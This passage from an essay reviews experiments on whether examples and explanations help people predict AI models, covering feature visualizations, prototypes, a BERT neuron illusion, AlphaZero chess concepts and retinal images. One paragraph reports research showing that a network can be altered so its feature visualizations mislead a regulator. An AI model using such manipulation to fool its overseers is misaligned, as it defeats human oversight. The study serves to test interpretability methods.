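*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task online with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks, to test whether larger and newer networks were easier to understand. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable numbers and were trained on about a million to 400 million images. With photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, and no network was easier to understand than InceptionV1,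 which was almost ten years old. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by using less extreme test photographs with the same reference images. In the mildest version, the more strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost all other photographs did. Accuracy still fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret in the first task were not necessarily easy in the harder ones.

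People seem to have learned to recognize the most extreme cases and little else. The harder test might have been unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its most active and to something else at lower levels, but Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate group at the top. The robin reader who could predict typical labels but not labels on snow had a similar problem, but the people in this study had trouble with ordinary photographs.

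### Predicting a classifier's decisions

A single unit is only a small part of a model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's final decisions. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and had passed a test on the explanation method they would use. One task was to predict whether a neural network would judge a movie review excerpt positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a network would put a person's income above $50,000, from a record of that person's details.

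The researchers chose the test items so that the network got half of them wrong. A student who always gave the right answer would therefore score 50%.

There were two kinds of test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

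Hase and Bansal compared five methods, including LIME. Anchor looks for a condition that almost guarantees the same output, and the "decision boundary" method changes an input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method used a network that gives each input the class of its most similar prototype, so the prototypes were part of the calculation and not just a summary of the data. It showed students the closest prototype and usually marked the words or details that mattered most for the match. The fifth method combined the other four.

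The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after students saw the explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. Before they saw them, their accuracy averaged about 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test.

| Method | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 (± 9.1) | +5.3 (± 10.6) |
| Anchor | +0.9 (± 10.5) | +5.7 (± 7.9) |
| Prototype | −2.6 (± 9.6) | +9.5 (± 8.6) |
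| Decision boundary | −0.9 (± 11.9) | +2.5 (± 11.6) |
| Combination | −2.1 (± 8.5) | +7.4 (± 9.4) |

Only the interval for prototypes in the counterfactual test excludes zero. This is encouraging for examples, but not very strong evidence. If none of the methods had any effect and the ten results were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one interval excluding zero. The lack of improvement in the forward test is also hard to interpret, because students couldn't look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

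After seeing only 16 examples without explanations, the students scored 70%, much better than they would have by assuming that the network was always right. They may have learned from the examples, but no group made predictions without seeing any, so the students may just have been good at guessing which reviews a computer would get wrong.

Results for two of the reviews suggest when a prototype helps. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Students had to predict its output when "bothers" replaced "sucks". The closest prototype was another review with mixed feelings, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. With this explanation or LIME's, five of six answers were right, compared with three of six before. In the second review, replacing three words changed the output from positive to negative. Here the method showed a prototype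 without marking any words, and Hase and Bansal themselves couldn't tell why the network had matched the two reviews. No method helped students with this review. Two reviews don't prove much, but the prototype with marked words is closer to what Mann calls an exemplar, and the one without them is a sample.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the network had made its decision. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions. More generally, the ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. Asking people whether they found examples helpful is therefore a poor way to judge the examples.

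*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the two-phase design to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Both people and language models serve as readers.

### People expect the classifier to agree with them

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues asked 631 people to predict which of two labels a classifier had given a photograph. One photograph showed a barn that the classifier had labeled "flagpole". Some participants also saw four examples, two from each category. To choose these, a program simulated a learner with a second network and looked for examples that would lead that network to give the photograph the same label as the classifier had. Some participants also saw saliency maps, and others got no explanation.

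The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the photographs in the experiment. The first two rows of this table are for hypothetical people, and the other two are for groups of participants.

| | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who knows the right label and assumes the classifier does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
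| Participants without an explanation | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Participants with well-chosen examples and maps | 79% | 44% | 55% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to give the same answer they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. Examples and maps together raised the overall accuracy of people's predictions by about five points, because people became better at predicting the classifier's mistakes.

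The examples don't seem to have caused this improvement. A comparison of all the groups found that the maps helped people predict mistakes, but the examples made no significant difference on average. Well-chosen examples were better than random ones only when the classifier was right. Examples helped most when people didn't know the categories well. Four labeled photographs can teach someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart how the breeds differ. That person can then predict the classifier's label whenever it is correct, without learning anything about how the classifier tells the breeds apart.

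Even the five-point improvement may overstate what people learned. The program used the classifier's answer for each photograph to choose the examples shown with it, so the examples could have revealed that answer. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases in their forward test to avoid this problem.

The results on familiarity are more informative about prior knowledge. To measure familiarity, seven other people rated whether they could tell the two categories apart. The more familiar the categories were, the better participants predicted the classifier's correct labels and the worse they predicted its mistakes. As with the horses and the copyright tag, but on a larger scale, knowing the subject helped people predict the model only when the model was right.

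Marking the relevant part of an example might help people look beyond their own interpretation of a picture. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tested this with 163 people. Participants saw photographs that a classifier had mislabeled, each next to a similar photograph from the training set. For half of these, boxes marked the part that had influenced the classifier and the matching part of the training photograph. One photograph showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labeled "lemon", and the box in the training photograph was around the pulp of a lemon.

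Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one of the two sets of pictures, ratings for ambiguous photographs like the pie averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. This is weak evidence, because the researchers picked out the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test. The ratings also don't measure whether people could predict what the classifier would do next. A box could simply make a wrong label look more reasonable, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge.

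### One neuron with three meanings

Readers can also find a clear pattern in the examples that isn't what the model responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers ran a large collection of sentences through the model and looked at the ones that most strongly activated a particular neuron. When the sentences were questions from the website Quora, the top ones for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The researchers could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

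They then tried the same neuron on other collections of sentences. The top examples from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. The top examples from novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each set of examples suggested a simple meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated.

To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences, with two readers per set, without knowing how a program had selected them. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 82% of the sets that came from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The similar results for neurons and random directions weaken the evidence that individual neurons have meanings. Across four collections, each neuron had on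 average 2.5 different patterns.

Part of the explanation is that BERT represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, which can be thought of as a location, and puts similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be near each other, and so to have something in common. Someone who looked up the northernmost towns in Italy would find that people there mostly speak German, and might conclude that "north" means German-speaking. If they looked up the northernmost towns in Spain, they might instead conclude that it means having a fishing harbor.

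The readers in this study were interpretability researchers, who knew far more about the model than most users would, but they still saw a misleading pattern. They discovered the problem by looking at a different collection of sentences, which someone with less expertise could also have done. They found evidence that some directions keep the same meaning across collections, so top examples aren't always misleading, but a reader can't tell from one collection whether they are.

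*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes a general requirement that a method should give consistent explanations in comparable cases, and that different methods should then agree. Neuron 221 would fail this requirement. Researchers can check for consistency and agreement even when nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's behavior, which is usually the case. Regnault similarly tested thermometers against each other without knowing the true temperature. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, since several methods can make the same mistake, but disagreement shows that something is wrong.

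### What a feature visualization can guarantee

Feature visualizations avoid this problem because they don't depend on a collection of photographs or sentences, but they have other problems. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations show something unrelated to what it normally responds to. The altered network classified photographs almost as accurately as before. A company could therefore mislead a regulator who relied on visualizations of its model.

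Most networks don't have a dishonest owner, so the researchers also looked for problems in an ordinary copy of InceptionV1. They took the visualization for a class, such as "cat", and compared the activity it caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of cats. As a baseline, they compared photographs of cats with photographs of other things. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network's response to cat photographs was about as different from its response to the cat visualization as from its response to photographs of other things, such as airplanes. The responses to the cat photographs and the visualization became more similar only in the last third.

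Geirhos and colleagues accept that a drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in texture and other fine details, but they would expect the two to activate similar units once the network starts to respond to parts of objects, such as paws. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because people in the earlier experiment got 82% of their predictions right using the visualizations. Their results do support their practical advice to use visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm the findings.

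They also prove a result that sounds very much like the circularity objection. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is a unit's activation for image *x*. Ideally, feature visualization finds the image with the highest activation, *f*<sub>max</sub>, and the image with the lowest, *f*<sub>min</sub>. Someone then uses these two images and their activations to predict the unit's response to every other image. Call this prediction *D*(*x*). For neural networks in general, whatever method the person uses, there is a possible unit *f*′ that has exactly the same two images and activations but for which

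max<sub>*x*</sub> |*f*′(*x*) − *D*(*x*)| ≥ (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>) / 2

If activations range from 0 to 1, the person's largest error for that unit is at least 0.5. They could guarantee an error no larger than this without looking at the images, by predicting 0.5 every time. The visualizations also can't guarantee that someone will know whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong assumptions about the unit, for instance that its response is a straight-line function of a single number. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only if we already know a lot about the network.

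The theorem rules out treating the visualization as sufficient by itself. Two units might both respond most strongly to the same picture of a robin on a lawn, although one of them also responds strongly to every empty lawn. A person would have to try other pictures to tell them apart. The near-chance scores in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder task suggest that this is a practical problem too. But the theorem does not show that people need to understand a network before they can learn from a visualization. It concerns guarantees that cover every unit that could exist, including very strange ones, and almost no learning from examples would meet that standard.

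### Descriptions written by language models

A sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features in a language model, far too many for people to examine, so researchers often have another language model describe them. It reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. To test the description, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

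Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative such a score is. They applied the procedure to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion adjustable numbers, then replaced those numbers with random ones and applied it again. A model with random numbers can't do anything useful with language, but in many cases the descriptions of its features scored about as well as those for the trained model. The difference was clearer for the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control condition where each occurrence of a word had a new random representation, so the test could detect a description that was simply wrong.

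The descriptions of the random models could still have been correct. Even a random network passes on some information about which word it has received, and "responds to the word *river*" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, in early and late layers alike, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular words. The scores didn't reflect this difference. A high score means that a description fits the examples, but the model may not have learned the feature in training or use it for anything.

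Language models can also replace people in prediction experiments. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a description of the task, studies examples with a classifier's outputs and sometimes an explanation, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for new examples. This is attractive because experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that using people to test all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1, a small network, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

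However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models in this role can make their predictions without using the explanation. A model that can already tell whether a movie review is positive, for example, may predict a classifier's output from the review alone. This would be the machine version of belief projection, and it would make a useless explanation look successful. Hase and Bansal's precaution of including as many wrong outputs as right ones should help here too. But even a well-designed test would show only what a language model can learn from the examples. A language model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so features it identifies immediately may never occur to a human reader.

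### Experts and beginners

Borowski and colleagues compared 10 experts on neural networks with 13 lay people and found no significant difference in how well they did at the task, though they had expected the experts to do better. The lay people got a simpler explanation, which described strongly activating images as a computer program's "favorite images". With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but it suggests that a reader doesn't need much technical knowledge to use examples of this kind.

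*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes similar, prototypical and counterfactual examples among twelve forms of explanation that people can understand without technical knowledge. The researchers developed designs for these explanations with 32 lay people, but didn't test whether anyone could predict a model's behavior afterwards.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates a reader's technical knowledge from knowledge of the subject and skill in analyzing data. According to the survey, experts in a subject rely less on explanations of single decisions, because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and are more interested in how the model works overall. Given what Yang and colleagues found when they compared familiar and unfamiliar categories, relying on their own judgment could make these experts worse at predicting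 a model's mistakes. This is a guess, because the study did not compare experts with beginners.

None of these experiments varied whether readers consider the relevant feature at all, which is the main concern of the reading version. Everyone in Borowski and colleagues' study could recognize fur, stripes and wheels, whether or not they knew anything about neural networks. The closest thing to evidence is the researchers' informal impression that people did well on parts of the network whose images shared a clear shape or part of an object. People seemed to do worse when the feature didn't match any human concept, or when the images had several things in common and it wasn't clear which mattered.

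A direct test could use the horse classifier. Two groups would see the same photographs and labels, but only one would be told beforehand that a small printed tag in the corner sometimes affects the label. Both groups would then predict the labels of new photographs, including cars with the tag and horses without it. The informed group should do better at first. The researchers could then show both groups pairs of photographs that differ only in the tag. If the uninformed group caught up, its members would have learned from examples about a feature they hadn't considered. If it didn't, the reading version would be right about features like this one, at least for readers who get no other help.

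## Whether examples can teach something no human knew

In an experiment with the horse classifier, the researchers would know about the tag before they chose the pictures. Even the people who discovered high-low frequency detectors already had the ideas of fine detail and blur. The hardest case for the selection version would be one where a procedure finds examples of a concept nobody has, and people then learn the concept from those examples. Researchers have tried this with chess positions, and something similar with medical images.

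### Chess positions from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search procedure uses the network to explore how a game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that even the best players lack, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

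They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Something the program had learned late in its training probably made the difference there. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones that its search had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network, that makes ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> as small as possible while

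*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*

Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> stands for the activations at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for those at the same step of a worse one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its number in *v* and adding the results. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. A list of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working program has to exclude it. If a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 for the preferred continuation and 2, 1 and 1 for the worse one, *v* could be (0, 1, 0). The researchers reversed the inequality to find what the preferred continuation avoids.

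Schut and colleagues call each such list a concept. They can calculate a concept without knowing what it means, but many match familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers collected positions in which the concept's inequalities held, which they call prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. It played the test positions better than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, mostly or entirely because no suitable student existed.

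The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then measured how accurately they could reconstruct each concept from the network's activations on each set. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction was consistently more accurate with AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

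This filter compares games, though, and players may know an idea that they rarely use. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective. The concept they describe in most detail combines improving one's own pieces with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and every strong player knows about both. AlphaZero's way of combining them seems new. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly exposed the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

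### Four grandmasters before and after

The four grandmasters included current and former world champions. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers decided at random which puzzles to use before and after the lesson, and they never labeled the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

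| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit these results would give one of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

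It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, note that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group could study AlphaZero's play in random positions and then solve the same final puzzles. If the control group improved as much, the grandmasters probably hadn't learned the particular concepts. The researchers made this comparison with the student program but not with people. Players this strong are scarce, but each could serve as their own control by studying examples of two concepts and then solving new puzzles on those two and two others.

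The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one.

If they did learn the concepts, they learned them without a definition, much as Kuhn's Johnny learned to recognize swans. The researchers couldn't have given them a definition, since they admit it isn't clear exactly what the positions for a concept have in common. By Mann's standard, correct judgments about new cases are still evidence of understanding, but with 47% correct, their understanding was probably far from complete.

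The study is still good evidence against the selection version of the objection. People designed the procedure and its filters, but they did not choose the positions by recognizing the concept in them. If AlphaZero itself counted as having the understanding, then any classifier would understand its own classifications. The required understanding would then always be available, and the objection would never prevent anyone from finding a good example.

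The study is much less informative about the reading version, because these readers knew more about chess than almost anyone else. Schut and colleagues chose them for this reason. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn things just beyond what they can do alone, and suspect that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching. Expertise may also have made learning harder. One concept in the 2023 version involved gaining space while having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position illustrating this concept before the lesson, but missed it in another afterwards. The researchers suggest that human players give more weight to rules such as bringing the king to safety early.

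### What the retina reveals about a patient's sex

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists can't do this. The network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one randomly chosen photograph from each sex, it would rank the two correctly 97% of the time.

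In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find features that such a network might use, and to teach those features to people. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, compared with about 1.8 million for Poplin's. Their network had an AUC of 0.73 on one set of test photographs and 0.66 on another.

The researchers then looked at saliency maps, which highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also used feature visualization to change real photographs so that the network would classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper edge around the disc. From these impressions, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses about differences that a computer could measure.

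Nine of the 14 claims held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again in another 400, so someone who had believed the pictures would have accepted more unsupported claims than supported ones. The five were that male eyes had, on average, more vessel branches, more branching points, a greater total length of vessels, more vessels in one quarter of the retina and a darker area around the optic disc. The claim that men have a larger optic disc held up in the first set but not the second.

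The confirmed differences are small. Male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen male eye has more branching points than a randomly chosen female eye only about 58% of the time. Zednik and Boelsen distinguish learning about the world from learning about a model, and these measurements of eyes offer only the first, because Delavari and colleagues did not test whether adding or removing vessels in a photograph would change the network's answer.

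They did test whether people could use the features. In each of 100 trials, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs saw one male and one female retina and tried to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the beginners 52.0%, about the same as guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, in which they read descriptions of the features, saw illustrations and practiced on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the beginners 66.2%.

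Years of examining eyes gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, which takes professionals years to learn. Beginners soon did about as well as the professionals once the researchers explained a simple distinguishing feature to them. In both cases, the hard part was finding the feature. For the retina, this took software to trace the vessels, two further sets of photographs, and a team that included an ophthalmologist.

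However, someone who already understood the task told the participants which features mattered, so this doesn't show whether they could have learned that from the illustrations alone. There was also no group that only practiced, so it is unclear how much people learned from the 50 pairs with feedback. And the participants learned a new fact about vessels and brightness, which they could already see, rather than a new concept.

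After training, people scored close to the small network but far below the 97% of Poplin's network. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, concludes in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that there are more differences to discover. Some of these may already be known. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues that combined measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and reached 77.9% accuracy. However, that study tested about 40 measurements without allowing for some looking useful by chance. Networks may also learn peculiarities of the photograph collections they are trained on. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a classifier whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source.

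### Pairs of pictures that differ in one respect

Somebody had to know about the tag to make the pair of car pictures with and without it. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a way to produce such pairs without knowing the feature first. They train a classifier, then train a second network to generate similar images. The training pushes this network to preserve whatever affects the classifier's output. The network has many internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the image. A program raises and lowers each setting in many images, finds the settings that change the classifier's output most, and generates pairs of images that differ in one of those settings.

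The researchers did this for eight tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest x-rays. A panel then discussed what had changed in each pair and why it might matter. The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, and either an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist, depending on the type of image.

Some pairs showed signs that doctors already use, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. Others showed that a classifier relied on something it shouldn't. In photographs of eyes, thicker eyeliner made one classifier more likely to predict low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia. The panel attributed this to low hemoglobin being common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. A few pairs suggested signs that might be new. For instance, paler eyelid edges made a classifier more likely to predict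 poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that diabetes might affect the oil glands in the eyelids, but the study did not test this.

Reading these pairs took less expertise than explaining them. Anyone can see that one eye has more eyeliner, and this is enough to understand part of what the classifier does. Explaining why eyeliner goes with low hemoglobin requires knowing who tends to have anemia and who wears makeup. Lang and colleagues included social scientists on the panel so that it wouldn't mistake social patterns for biological ones.

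For some pairs, however, even the experts on the panel couldn't clearly describe or explain the change, though animations made it visible. These cases come closest to a feature that nobody has a concept for. An expert might still have learned to recognize the change in new photographs and predict its effect on the classifier, much as the grandmasters improved without anyone describing the concepts to them. The researchers did not test this. Their method works best on standardized images and struggles with varied backgrounds and poses, so it would probably be less useful for photographs of robins in gardens.

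*The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews a different approach, in which programs look for anything unusual in images of the retina. These programs can find known signs of disease without labels from specialists, but they are better at detecting signs with strong contrast and clear structure. Indistinct signs, which doctors are presumably more likely to have overlooked, remain hard to detect.

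### Features that people may be unable to see

All these methods assume that people can perceive the feature once they see a good example. Mann considers the objection that image classifiers may rely on features too foreign for people to perceive even then. The main evidence for this objection is adversarial images, such as photographs that a network mislabels because of a little added noise.

A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that these reflect real patterns in the images, not malfunctions. They altered photographs very slightly so that a network would misclassify them, for example labeling a dog as a cat. Then they trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels, which would look like mistakes to a person. Yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The slight changes must have contained patterns that help to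 distinguish cats from dogs, although people can't see them.

Mann replies with evidence that people and networks are not so different. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some adversarial images also mislead people who see them only briefly. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images, including some that look like meaningless patterns, and asked them to guess which label a network had given each one. When people chose from a limited set of labels, they picked the network's label more often than they would have by chance.

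This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person can pick "baseball" over "lobster" for a pattern with a curved red line without knowing what else the network responded to. Marin Dujmović and colleagues reexamined the question in 2020 and found much less agreement between people and networks. The amount of agreement depended on the choice of images and labels, and for some types of adversarial image there was none.

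AlphaZero is better evidence for Mann's side. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. A network can therefore develop some of the same concepts as people without copying people. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, which may leave less room for a network's concepts to differ from ours than millions of pixels do.

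Mann also argues that if classifiers relied only on unintelligible features, probably no other kind of explanation would work either. This goes too far, because people could still measure a feature they can't see, just as Delavari and colleagues used software to count branching points. A graph might then show how the classifier's output depends on the measurement, even if no picture could show the feature itself. Exaggerating a feature might also help in some cases, since Lang and colleagues could make subtle changes visible by turning a setting up and down. But a strongly exaggerated feature may no longer affect the classifier in the same way, so researchers would have to check the classifier's output for the altered picture.

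### New words for a machine's concepts

People may also be able to see a feature they have no word for. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one, and that a new concept may need a new term. They avoided this problem by teaching with chess positions alone.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts they need to learn, and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. To show how this could work, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. In both cases, people taught a machine a concept they already understood. It would be harder to teach people a word for a concept only the machine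 has.

A new word could show people which examples belong together, though it wouldn't convey the concept by itself, just as "sepia" doesn't convey a color to someone who has never seen it. The four-year-olds who saw a bicycle and a tricycle with the same made-up name had a reason to compare them, whereas the grandmasters saw no names. One could repeat the chess study with a made-up name on every puzzle for half of the concepts, and check whether players learned those concepts better.

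Descriptions of the new words may be less helpful. In a later study, Hewitt and colleagues asked language models to explain the new words they had learned, then tested the explanations by giving them to a model as instructions. Some explanations produced the right behavior even though they seemed, to a person, unrelated to the concept.
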